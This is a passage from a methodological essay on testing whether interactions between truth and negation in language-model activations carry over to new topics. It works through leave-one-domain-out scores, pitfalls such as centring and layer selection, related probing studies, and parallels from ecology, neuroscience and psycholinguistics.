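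The algebra is the same as for truth and negation, with K, the vector for the product of truth and domain, in place of I. Along the direction of a difference-of-means probe trained on geography, the gap between true and false sentences in the other domain is therefore proportional to

$$(A+K)\cdot(A-K) = \lVert A \rVert^2 - \lVert K \rVert^2.$$

The table gives the results when A and K are at right angles, assuming normally distributed noise and a gap of four standard deviations in the training domain. The AUROC in that domain is then 0.998.

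| Length of K relative to A | Share of the gap that remains in the new domain | AUROC in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −38% | 0.14 |

The main objection in the comments concerns the fourth premise. One commenter expected activations to vary much more along the directions of basic properties than along those of their products. This matters because, as the second row shows, when K is half as long as A, the probe still ranks most pairs in the new domain correctly, although it has picked up the product and its scores there are closer together. The post gives some evidence for the commenter's view from a principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. "Contains 'not'" showed up in the first component and "begins with Alice" in the third, but their XOR became visible only from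 about the sixth. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but transfer from affirmed to negated statements was worse. So K seems to be short for an irrelevant name and longer for negation, which changes what a sentence means.

It is less clear why a model would have a direction for a useless product. Commenters suggested that such products are side effects of other computations, or that a model computes many combinations because some turn out to be useful. Pure chance seems unlikely, because when the post's experiment was repeated on a model with shuffled weights, the XOR probe did not beat the 75% accuracy that an ordinary "or" achieves.

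Work on toy networks supports the idea that an interaction can be a by-product. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to report, for every pair among 100 on/off inputs, whether both were on. Only three inputs were on at a time. Each hidden neuron contributed to all 4,950 answers, and a different weighting of the same neurons could produce any other function of two inputs, including XOR, which the networks were not trained to compute. However, with the simplified neuron outputs that Newgas tabulates, reading the XOR of two inputs takes weights more than twice as large as reading one of the inputs. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so it would favour the plain property over the product.

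Another disagreement was over whether the argument describes anything new. One commenter said it describes an ordinary spurious correlation, since truth and the product coincide in the training data. The reply was that researchers can look for correlations between basic properties and balance those properties, but they cannot balance every product of a property with something that never varies in their data. When testing an interaction, for example, balancing truth against negation within a topic does not balance a product that involves the topic.

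The same argument applies to the interaction between truth and negation, with I in place of A, and a vector L for the product of truth, negation and domain in place of K. The interaction is then I + L in one domain and I − L in the other, and the table holds with these substitutions. The outcome now depends on whether a three-way product is weaker than a two-way one. The commenter who stressed the strength of basic properties expected it to be weaker, either because by-products fade as more properties are involved or because products of three properties are rarely useful. The counterargument was that the two-way products in the experiments already looked useless, so uselessness cannot explain why a model would stop at two. The experiments in the post cover only two-way products, so the length of L relative to I is still unknown.

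The sign reversal happens only with two domains coded as opposites. With many domains, J(cities) need not be the opposite of J(animals). If the two are unrelated and there is no shared interaction, a direction fitted on one domain will score above chance in some other domains and below chance in others, with an average near 0.5.

### Why a random split does not notice

Suppose the six topics share no interaction, but each has its own interaction vector with a length of five standard deviations of the noise. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so assume the six are exactly perpendicular to each other and to the main effects. Suppose also that there are enough sentences to estimate them without error.

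If a researcher splits the sentences at random, all six topics appear in the training set. The fitted direction is the sum of the six vectors, rescaled to length one, and each topic's vector has a component of 5/√6, or about 2.04, along it. In every topic, the XOR sentences therefore average 2.04 above the centre and the others 2.04 below. This gap of 4.08 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.998 on the test sentences. Breaking the result down by topic would not raise suspicion, because the score is equally high in all six.

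When cities are left out of training, the probe's direction is the sum of the other five topics' vectors. These are all at right angles to the vector for cities, so the AUROC for cities is 0.5. The same happens when any other topic is left out. Both this test and the random split use the same model, sentences and type of probe, and both test the probe on sentences it has not seen. The random split gives a near-perfect score because every topic has sentences in both the training set and the test set.

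This problem arises wherever observations come in groups with common causes. An ecologist predicting where a plant grows may have records from hundreds of sites, and neighbouring sites share soil, weather and history. If the test sites are chosen at random, most of them lie next to a training site, and a model can score well by fitting local patterns that may not hold elsewhere. Ecologists therefore hold out whole regions, a method known as blocked cross-validation. A random split is still the right choice for filling gaps between surveyed sites, but it gives too optimistic an estimate of accuracy in a new region. Holding out a region can give too pessimistic an estimate if its climate is unlike any in the training data and the model is only meant for climates like those it was trained on.

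### Essays and wrong answers

No study seems to have compared the two kinds of split for an interaction. Two studies measured the difference for single properties, where the domain-specific part corresponds to K in the argument above, and they show how large the loss can be.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict writers' proficiency in a foreign language from activations. They used 6,049 texts by language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages and rated on the European scale, which starts at A1 (beginner). They ran the texts through seven embedding models and trained five types of probe on every fifth layer. In one condition they tested on a random 20% of the texts. In the other they held out one entire collection for testing and repeated this for all nine, which is the leave-one-domain-out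 procedure with collections as domains.

They measured agreement between predicted and actual ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Random 20% of texts | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline: text length, sentence length, word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |
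| Lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The average for the probes falls by 35%, but the last row is more informative. The activations seem to add a good deal to word and letter counts on familiar collections, but most of that advantage disappears on a new collection. No average in the results is below chance.

The ratings in each collection suggest that the probes had learned to recognise the collections. Only two of the 806 Italian texts are rated above B1, while only one of the 488 texts in one of the English collections is rated below it. A probe can therefore predict the rating fairly well from the collection alone, but this does not help with a collection left out of training. The collections also differ in language, essay question and rating method, so the study cannot show which of these differences caused the drop. Some of the drop may also come from using kappa, which tends to be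 lower when the ratings cover a narrow range, as they do within several of the collections.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied individual neurons whose activity predicts that a model's answer is wrong. They tested five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. For each model and domain, they trained a classifier that selects a small set of predictive neurons, then tested it on all six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in the others. This is a harsher test than leaving one domain out, because a classifier trained on one domain instead of five can't average out that domain's peculiarities.

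Of the 150 transfers to another domain, 42 had an AUROC below 0.5. The lowest was 0.210, for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi take such results as evidence of "active interference", meaning that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. This is hard to accept as a general fact about code and morality, because the same transfer gives 0.488, 0.529, 0.651 and 0.662 in the other four models. Averaged over models, only two of the 30 pairs of domains are below 0.5, the lower at 0.470. The domain-specific parts therefore seem more likely to point in unrelated directions than in systematically opposite ones. Sampling error in the test set probably does not explain the value of 0.210 by itself, because with 66 test questions, and assuming half of the answers were wrong, chance would give 0.5 with a standard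 error of about 0.07. So the reversal may be real for that model and that classifier. However, switching off the selected neurons in three of the other models changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, which gives little support to the idea that these neurons cause errors in one domain and prevent them in another.

Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields rely on structured logical reasoning. But these are the only two domains with multiple-choice questions. General knowledge required free text, finance required one of three labels, and morality and code required one of two. The classifiers may have learnt what a wrong choice between lettered options looks like, in which case the relevant domains are answer formats rather than fields of knowledge.

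## The leave-one-domain-out test, step by step

Once a researcher has an interaction vector I(d) for each topic, the test itself takes only a few lines of arithmetic:

1. In each domain d, average the activations in each of the four cells, and calculate I(d) from the four averages.
2. Set one domain aside, say cities, and average the interaction vectors of the other five.
3. Divide this average by its length to get a direction, u(−d), where "−d" means "without domain d".
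4. Take the dot product of u(−d) with I(d), the interaction vector of the domain set aside. This is the held-out score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other domains.
6. Report all six scores as well as their mean.

Dividing by five makes no difference to the direction, so a sum will do in place of the average:

$$u(-d) = \frac{\sum_{d' \neq d} I(d')}{\left\lVert \sum_{d' \neq d} I(d') \right\rVert}, \qquad s(d) = u(-d)\cdot I(d).$$

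In the held-out topic, the average activation of the XOR sentences (true affirmed and false negated) differs from that of the other sentences by 2I(d). The score is therefore half that difference, measured along a direction that comes entirely from the other topics.

The individual scores matter because a mean can hide a reversal. If five topics have the same interaction vector, of length 1, and the sixth has its exact opposite, the scores are 1 for the five and −1 for the sixth. The mean is 0.67, which could be mistaken for a slightly weaker interaction that all six topics share.

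An AUROC computed by projecting the eight held-out sentences onto u(−d) can miss an interaction that the held-out score detects, because the main effects may also be large along that direction. For example, if truth and affirmation each add or subtract 3 and the interaction adds or subtracts 1, the XOR cells score 7 and −5, and the other two cells both score −1. The XOR sentence scores higher in half of the pairs that match an XOR sentence with a non-XOR sentence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The held-out score is correctly 1 because the main effects cancel in I(d). An AUROC is more useful if the researcher first removes from u(−d) any component along the main effects in the training topics, but this helps only to the extent that the new topic has similar main effects.

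### Two examples with six topics

Suppose again that the six topics share nothing and that their interaction vectors are at right angles to each other, this time with length 1. If a researcher fits one direction to all six topics and then scores the same topics on it, each topic has an in-sample score of 1/√6, or about 0.41. This looks like a modest but very consistent interaction, yet the held-out score is 0 in every topic.

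Now suppose each topic's interaction also includes a shared vector of length 1, at right angles to the six topic-specific vectors. The sum over all the topics contains six copies of the shared vector and one of each specific vector, so its length is √(36 + 6) = 6.48. Its dot product with any one topic's interaction is 6 + 1 = 7, which gives an in-sample score of 7/6.48 = 1.08. With one topic left out, the sum has length √(25 + 5) = 5.48 and its dot product with the left-out topic's interaction is 5, so the held-out score is 0.91.

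The true length of the shared part is 1. The in-sample score overshoots because each topic helped to determine the direction on which it is scored. The held-out score undershoots because the specific parts of the five training topics tilt the direction away from the shared vector. If the shared part has length a, the specific parts have length b, and there are D topics, then

$$\text{in-sample} = \sqrt{a^2 + \frac{b^2}{D}}, \qquad \text{held-out} = \frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/(D-1)}}.$$

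Noise has nearly the same effect as a domain-specific interaction, because the errors in different topics are unrelated. With two sentences per cell, 4,096 dimensions and a noise variance of 1, the error in each I(d) is about √512, or 22.6, long. Using this for b, six topics with no interaction whatsoever have an in-sample score of about 9.2 and a held-out score of about 0. If all six share an interaction of length 5, the figures are 10.5 and 2.2. So the held-out score is too low when sentences are few, but noise does not create a positive score on average. (Whether a particular mean is far enough from zero to be evidence is a matter for a significance test.)

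The first example also shows why a leave-one-out direction should not be compared with the direction from all domains. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) makes this comparison for a probe that distinguishes rule-based from consequence-based framings of moral questions, a single property rather than an interaction. When each of four sources was left out in turn, the probe reached an accuracy of at least 0.90 on three of them, with a mean of 0.967, and failed on the fourth. The paper still calls the direction "geometrically stable" because the leave-one-out directions had cosines of 0.731 to 0.900 with the direction from all four sources. But each leave-one-out direction shares three sources with the full direction. If the full direction were a plain average of four equally long vectors at right angles, one per source, the cosine would be √(3/4), or about 0.87, even though the sources had nothing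 in common. A fitted probe need not be a plain average, but cosines in this range are hardly evidence of a shared direction. The failure on the fourth source is more informative. The paper attributes it to the nearly identical opening phrases of that source's two framings, which suggests that the probe relied on opening phrases in the other three.

### How subtracting the mean forces negative scores

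Centring data is a routine step, but centring the interaction vectors ruins the test. Let a researcher subtract the average of all six from each one, and call the results C(d). These add up to zero, so any five of them add up to minus the sixth:

$$\sum_{d' \neq d} C(d') = -C(d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(d) = -\lVert C(d) \rVert.$$

Every held-out score is now negative, whatever the data. The cosine between the direction and the held-out vector is exactly −1, which is the easiest way to recognise the mistake.

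| | Nothing shared | Shared vector added |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample score | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| Held-out score | 0 | 0.91 |
| Held-out score after centring | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The last row is the same in both columns because centring removes the shared vector, which the test is meant to find. Using more topics doesn't help, since the cosine is −1 however many there are. Subtracting only the average of the training topics doesn't help either, because their vectors then sum to zero, which leaves no direction to normalise.

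Few people would do this on purpose, but it can happen by accident. Software for principal component analysis usually subtracts the mean of its inputs by default, so using it to reduce the six interaction vectors to a few components has this effect. Fitting one model with a pooled interaction term to all the topics and then testing the residuals has the same effect. The word-by-class interactions of Houghton and colleagues average to zero over the words by construction, so leaving out one word at a time would also produce a spurious reversal.

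Subtracting a topic's average activation, however, is harmless because the average is the same in all four cells and cancels from I(d). Shu similarly subtracts the mean of each complete group of prompts, one that contains every combination of the factors, before projecting activations onto an interaction direction fixed in advance. The subtraction requires no labels.

### Existence, direction and size

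A held-out score is the length of I(d) multiplied by the cosine of its angle with u(−d). A score of 1 can come from an interaction of length 1 that points in exactly the same direction as u(−d), or from one of length 10 at an angle of about 84 degrees. A score of 0 can mean that the held-out topic has no interaction, or that it has a strong one perpendicular to u(−d). Distinguishing these cases takes three measurements.

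We can test whether a topic has an interaction at all using data from that topic alone, by computing the split-half dot product with one wording of each fact in each half. A positive result may be due only to words that both wordings contain.

The direction is harder to measure with few sentences. If all six topics had an identical interaction of length 5, the held-out score would be about 2.2, as calculated above, but the noisy estimate of I(d) would have a length of about 23, so the cosine would be near 0.1 even though the topics agree perfectly. A better measure divides the average dot product between different topics by the average dot product between the two wordings within a topic. The first average estimates the squared length of the shared interaction, and the second estimates that squared length plus the average squared length of the domain-specific parts. The ratio is 1 if all the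 topics agree, 0 if they have nothing in common, and 0.5 in the second of the two examples.

Comparing the held-out scores shows whether the interaction is equally strong in each topic. If the score is 5 for cities and 1 for animals, and the corrected cosines are equal, the interaction has the same direction in both topics but is stronger for cities. The claim "Truth and negation interact in the same way in every topic" may or may not cover strength, and the researcher should say which before running the test.

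A very large interaction in one topic can also dominate the direction used to test the others. Suppose I(d) is (10, 0) for cities and (0, 1) for each of the other five topics. With animals left out, the training vectors add up to (10, 4), and the score for animals is only 0.37, even though four of the five training topics have the same I(d) as animals. Rescaling each I(d) to length one before averaging raises the score to 0.97. But a topic with no interaction, whose I(d) is pure noise, then counts as much as any other. Either version is defensible if the researcher chooses it in advance.

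### What to choose inside the training domains

A model with 32 layers gives 32 possible scores for cities. If there were no interaction and the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would on average be about two standard errors above zero. Neighbouring layers are similar, so this upward bias is smaller in practice, but each further option (another token position, another way of scaling) adds to it. Every such choice therefore has to be made using only the training topics or before seeing the data.

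The same rule applies to steps that do not look like choices. If the researcher divides each dimension by its standard deviation, the standard deviations should come from the training topics alone. If the probe is a regression with a penalty on large weights, the researcher should use only the training topics to set the strength of the penalty. The plain average of interaction vectors has no such setting, which is an advantage with 48 sentences. Principal components are the easiest to overlook, because calculating them takes no labels. But components calculated on all six topics retain directions along which the sentences about cities vary, whereas sentences on a truly new topic could not have influenced which directions were kept. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) calculates directions, scaling and components from the training folds only. That paper predicts properties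 such as the locations of places, from activations and from fixed word vectors, and does not deal with interactions.

The most detailed research on choosing settings for unseen domains is in image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three selection rules on seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. The study left out each domain in turn for testing and tried 20 random settings per algorithm. The last column gives the average accuracy of ordinary training, which minimises the error on all the training domains together.

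| Rule | How it selects | What it assumes | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Best accuracy on a 20% sample reserved from each training domain | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Best average when each training domain is left out in turn, followed by retraining on all of them | All domains come from one population | 63.8% |
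| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Best accuracy on a sample from the test domain | Access to the test domain | 68.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard the oracle as a valid way to measure performance, and they ask researchers to label results that use it. Using the oracle can also change which method looks best. Invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm designed for unseen domains, scores higher than ordinary training under the oracle rule (69.2% against 68.9%) but lower under the other two rules.

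The second rule's low figure is no reason to avoid it here. About four-fifths of its deficit against the first rule comes from one collection, Colored MNIST, where the figure for ordinary training drops from 52.0% to 34.2%. In Colored MNIST, the relation between image and label differs between domains by design. The collection also has only three domains, so setting aside one for testing and another for selection leaves only one for training.

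For interactions, the first rule would choose the layer where the interaction is strongest in the training topics, and that interaction may be specific to those topics. The second rule favours a layer where the interaction carries over to a new topic, which is what the researcher wants to test. The researcher sets cities aside and runs the whole test on the other five topics at every layer, each time fitting on four and scoring the fifth, then picks the layer with the best average. After choosing the layer, the researcher calculates the direction from all five topics at that layer and scores cities. Comparing layers requires a common unit, such as the spread of scores within a cell of the training topics, because activations tend to grow with depth and raw scores would favour late layers. The selected layer may differ from one held-out topic to the next, so a report should list the layer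 used for each.

The simplest alternative is to fix the layer beforehand. Barenholtz fixed it at layer 19 of 32, about 60% of the way through the model, when holding out whole continents or, for historical figures, whole blocks of years. For the ordinary split into training and test names, Barenholtz chose the layer by validation within the training names.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) separates selection from testing in another way. Armstrong studies how a model's own yes/no answer to one question about an item, such as chess, shifts its answer to the next. The study covers 22 models and 120 items from four domains (activities, foods, animals and social groups). For each question, Armstrong subtracts the activation after "No" from the activation after "Yes". Armstrong uses half of the items to choose the layers and attention heads, and reports results from the other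 half. In part of the analysis, the shared direction for a pair of questions is the rescaled average over the three other domains. These are steps 2 and 3 of the test, with a simple difference in place of an interaction.

But both halves contain things from all four domains, and each domain's questions are the same in both. So the domain that Armstrong leaves out when computing the direction still influences the choice of layer. The causal experiments, which remove a direction from the model's activations, use a direction computed from all four domains, so their results support a claim about new things from those domains but not about a new domain.

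### A verdict that depended on the layer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule for choosing a layer can matter. They too study a single property, whether a question is unanswerable. Two of their six datasets contain mathematical problems with missing information, two contain questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and two include questions nobody knows the answer to. They trained logistic regression probes on the activations of six open-weight models and set the scaling and penalties using only the training data.

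In the leave-one-domain-out version, Kamiński and colleagues held out one kind of unanswerable question at a time. For Gemma4-31B, the AUROC was 0.780 on mathematics, 0.939 on passages and 0.812 on questions nobody can answer. For Granite4.1-8B, it was 0.665, 0.900 and 0.770. These scores come from whichever layer did best on the held-out data, and the paper calls them an optimistic upper bound. Because picking the best layer can only raise the score, the results can support a claim that transfer is weak but can't establish that it is strong.

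Their main comparison trained a probe on each of four datasets and tested it on each of the others. Before running it, they fixed a rule for the verdict. If the average AUROC on other datasets was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets, they would conclude that the datasets do not share one representation, which they call "dissociation". They tried two ways of choosing the layer:

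| Choice of layer | Does the target dataset influence it? | Drop, Qwen3.6-27B | Drop, Gemma4-12B | Verdict of dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer for all, with the best average AUROC within datasets | Yes | 0.145 | 0.153 | 4 of 6 models |
| A layer for each training dataset, chosen on that dataset alone | No | 0.213 | 0.244 | 6 of 6 models |

The first way of choosing the layer uses only probe performance within each dataset, not transfer scores, but the target is one of those datasets. The verdicts for two models depended on which way was used. The second way also lets the layer vary between training datasets, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the target's influence. Even at the common layer, two of the four verdicts were close to the boundary.

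The common layer was also sensitive to which datasets were included. When Kamiński and colleagues added two more, it moved in three of the six models. The lowest AUROC for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, one of the passage datasets, fell from 0.66 to 0.38, although nothing about those datasets had changed. A rule fixed in advance is therefore not enough if the layer is left open. (The rule was only just in advance: they recorded it in their own repository 12 minutes before the first result.)

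They also built a detector with a fixed threshold from their leave-one-domain-out probes. In the two models they analysed this way, it flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematical questions as unanswerable and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Yet the probes ranked questions within a dataset better than chance in seven of eight cases. The scores of a whole dataset had shifted relative to the threshold. Such a shift cancels in I(d), which is a good reason to score an interaction by a contrast within the held-out domain.

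### Testing every pair of domains

Kamiński and colleagues' main comparison is a full train-by-test matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. It shows which training domains produce a positive leave-one-domain-out score. Among six topics, for example, cities and inventors might have the same interaction vector, perhaps because both mention countries, while the other four vectors are at right angles to it and to each other. If all six vectors have length 1, the held-out scores are 0.45 each for cities and inventors and 0 for the other topics. Off the diagonal, the matrix has a 1 for training on cities and testing on inventors, a 1 for the reverse, and a 0 everywhere else, showing that cities score above 0 only because inventors are in the training set.

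In Kamiński and colleagues' matrix, the two mathematical datasets transferred to each other with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 in all six models, and the two passage datasets with 0.77 to 0.90. However, transfer between two domains can also result from differences in wording. The two datasets with unknowable questions draw their answerable questions from a different source than their unanswerable ones, and a classifier that saw only the words transferred between these datasets with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91.

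The matrix is a weaker test because each row relies on a single domain. If the interaction is identical in all topics, with length 5 and the same noise as before, a direction estimated from one topic's eight sentences has an expected score of about 1.1 in another topic, compared with 2.2 for a direction estimated from five topics. With 48 sentences, leaving one domain out should therefore be the main test, and the matrix can help interpret it. The cosines between the six interaction vectors contain almost the same information as the matrix, and there are only 15 of them.

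Some researchers train on one domain because that is the situation they want to study. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, wanted a detector of false answers that works on other datasets after training on one, so they trained on each of six datasets and tested on an equal mixture of the other five. A score on the mixture can't show which of the five datasets the detector failed on. Shlomi and colleagues used both designs, training on one type of planning puzzle or on eight before testing on another.

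### Cross-condition generalisation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a closely related test, which holds out experimental conditions. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learnt to respond to four images. The correct responses to all four images occasionally switched without warning, so the monkeys had to track which of two contexts they were in. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. An ordinary decoder for the context is trained on some trials from all eight conditions and tested on other trials from the same eight. Bernardi and colleagues instead trained the decoder on some of the conditions, tested it on the others, and averaged its performance over the possible ways of dividing them. They call this average cross-condition generalisation performance.

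The two measures can differ widely. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, shortly after an image appeared, the ordinary decoder identified the context with about 0.9 accuracy, while cross-condition performance was at chance. In another part, before the image appeared, the figures were about 0.9 and 0.8. The neurons carried information about the context in both cases, but its form carried over to new conditions only in the second.

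The leave-one-domain-out test for interactions is a special case of this method. The 48 sentences have 24 conditions (four cells in each of six topics), the variable to decode is the XOR of truth and affirmation, and the conditions held out are the four cells of one topic. Averaging over all possible divisions, as Bernardi and colleagues do, would be a mistake here. One division, for instance, trains the XOR decoder on true sentences and tests it on false ones. In the notation of the decomposition, the training direction is then that of B + I and the gap in the test cells is 2(I − B), so the result has the sign of

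$$(B+I)\cdot(I-B) = \lVert I \rVert^2 - \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

This is negative whenever the main effect of affirmation is longer than the interaction, even if every topic has exactly the same interaction. Holding out all four cells of a topic together avoids this problem because the main effects cancel.

Good cross-condition performance for truth itself is a different finding, because it only requires A to be longer than I. Bernardi and colleagues describe the extreme case of no interaction, where the four averages form a square. Decoders for both variables then generalise, and no linear decoder can read their XOR. A moderate distortion of the square makes the XOR readable while both decoders still generalise.

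Their second measure, the parallelism score, is the cosine between the directions that separate the two groups in different sets of conditions. For truth, it is the cosine between A + I and A − I. For a shared interaction, the corresponding cosine is between the I(d) of two topics. Bernardi and colleagues report the highest value across all ways of pairing the conditions, but here the topics already fix the pairs, so there is no maximum to take.

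Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using a text version of the task with nonsense words such as "baf" and "zir" instead of images. In some sessions, a model made one error after a switch and then responded correctly to words it had not yet seen in the new context. They report that activations in these sessions showed the geometry that supports generalisation across conditions more strongly than in sessions where the model relearnt the words one by one.

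One of the interactions in their design can also be described as a main effect. The correct response to every word reverses with the context, so the two words that require "left" in the first context require "right" in the second. Which pair a word belongs to is therefore equivalent to the XOR of context and response. If the factors were word pair and context instead, word pair would be a main effect and response would be the interaction.

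## What a small stimulus set can show

The leave-one-domain-out test produces six scores on the 48 sentences. Those six scores are the only evidence on whether a claim holds for untested topics, however many sentences each tested topic contains.

### Six topics are six observations

Psychologists argued about this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a researcher tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs by showing volunteers 20 of each. Testing more volunteers makes the averages for those 40 words more precise, but the difference may still come from the particular words. In 1973 Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to researchers' mistake of analysing their data as if the chosen words were the only ones of interest, then drawing conclusions about language in general. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), who trace Clark's argument back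 to work by Coleman in 1964, explain that words have to count as a sample because there are far too many possible words and sentences to test them all.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) make a similar point with cat food. A company measures how much cats eat of two recipes, and an ordinary t-test on the measurements gives a p-value of 0.09. But the measurements come from only seven cats, and each cat has its own preference between the recipes. To predict what a new cat will do, the company must compare the average preference with how much preferences vary from cat to cat. Likewise, a researcher who wants to predict the interaction in a new topic must compare the average interaction with how much it varies from topic to topic.

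Experiments that test people on words have to generalise over both the people and the words. The F1 test treats the people as a sample and the words as fixed, and the F2 test does the reverse. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated both tests and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate, so a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. Min F′ combines the two tests, but it is too cautious when the words differ little from each other or when the treatment affects everyone similarly.

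A study of one language model has no equivalent of the volunteers, because the model computes the same activation every time it processes the same sentence. In a study of several models, the models are the equivalent, but if they all process the same sentences, agreement among their results can't make up for a shortage of topics.

Some of Clark's critics thought good design could solve the problem. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that F1 is enough if researchers carefully match the words across conditions or rotate them through the conditions. Either method removes differences between the words' averages, but not differences in how the words respond to the treatment. The 48 sentences are already matched in this sense, since every topic has all four cells, so its average activation cancels from I(d). J(d) does not cancel,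 and each new topic has its own J(d).

### Do topics form a population?

Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument to tasks, research sites and everything else psychologists hope to generalise over. According to *The generalizability crisis* (2020), psychologists state their hypotheses in general terms, but their statistical models usually treat only the participants as a sample. One of Yarkoni's examples is a project in which dozens of researchers around the world repeated an experiment on whether describing a face makes it harder to recognise. They tested a very large number of participants but showed them all the same video. If the effect varies even moderately from video to video, the project reveals little about faces in general.

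Yarkoni (2022) answered the article's 38 commentaries in *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis*. One commentary, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), objects that nobody can define the universe of possible ways to test a psychological concept, so treating a study as a sample from it makes no sense. The same objection applies to topics. Nobody drew cities and animals at random from a list of all topics, because no such list exists, and the variance τ² between topics is only as well defined as that list. But the claim that a model represents truth and negation jointly already covers topics beyond the six. The researcher can either describe those topics, however roughly, or restrict the claim to the six.

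*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that generality comes from a theory of what the observations have in common, not from accumulating observations, especially since people behave differently once their knowledge changes. The point about changing knowledge has less force for a language model whose weights are fixed, but the main point still applies. If a researcher showed that certain attention heads carry "not" to the end of the sentence and reverse the truth signal there, this would be a better reason to expect the interaction in a seventh topic than six positive scores. But such a theory also makes a prediction about the seventh topic, which the researcher would check by testing on a held-out topic.

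Other critics, following Karl Popper, deny that scientists generalise from samples. They think scientists propose theories and try to refute them, so a new setting is useful because a theory might fail there. They also have a reason to hold out a topic, but they would say that a theory that passes has survived a test, not that it has become probable.

Another objection is that, in practice, every further factor that researchers treat as a sample adds uncertainty, and nobody can sample topics, templates, languages and models all at once. They have to judge which factors matter. Topics clearly matter in some cases. For example, the error-predicting neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi studied did much worse outside their own domain.

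### A linear probe can fit any labels

A perfect fit to all 48 sentences is no evidence of an interaction, and counting equations shows why. Suppose the researcher assigns each sentence a label y of +1 or −1 in any way at all, and looks for weights w and a constant c such that

$$w \cdot x_i + c = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 48.$$

These are 48 equations with 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and the constant). They have a solution for every choice of labels as long as no activation is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. A linear probe can then reproduce any of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) ways to label the sentences.

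Real activations are almost always in general position. One exception is in LLaMA3-8B, where every full stop has the same activation before the first layer, so no probe could separate the sentences from those activations. Adding sentences helps only when there are very many of them, since even with 8,194 a linear probe could still fit half of all possible labellings perfectly.

A simpler probe has the same problem. Suppose the activations are pure noise with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and the researcher takes the difference between the means of two random groups of 24. The squared length of this difference is about 4,096 × (1/24 + 1/24), or 341, so the two groups are about 18 standard deviations apart along the fitted direction. The same direction would have an AUROC of 0.5 on new sentences.

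A perfect fit becomes informative if the researcher first reduces the activations to five principal components without using the labels. The probe can then perfectly fit only about one labelling in 81 million, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But a probe that fits perfectly might still have learnt the vocabulary of the six topics.

### More topics or more wordings

Whether to write more sentences about the same topics or to add topics is a question with a numerical answer. Suppose the researcher scores K topics along a direction fixed in advance, with m repetitions in each. A repetition is one wording in all four cells, so it takes four sentences. Let τ² now be the variance of the topics' true scores, and σ² the variance that noise adds to the score from a single repetition. The mean score then has variance

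$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}.$$

More repetitions reduce only the second term, while more topics reduce both. The table uses τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1:

| Topics | Wordings per topic | Sentences | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 48 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 1 | 48 | 0.104 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 96 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 2 | 96 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
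| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 | 0.20 |

To match the precision of 12 topics with two wordings each, a researcher with six topics would need eight wordings each, or 192 sentences instead of 96. The table overstates the benefit of adding wordings, because it assumes that the noise in two wordings of the same fact is unrelated.

For a fixed number of sentences, the best design under the formula is to cover as many topics as possible with one wording each. But the split-half dot product within a topic requires at least two wordings, so two per topic is a reasonable compromise.

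### Scores that share training data

The formula assumes that the direction was fixed beforehand. In the leave-one-domain-out test, the six scores are not independent, because their directions are trained on overlapping data. For example, the directions used to score cities and animals share four of their five training topics, and each of these two topics helps determine the direction used to score the other.

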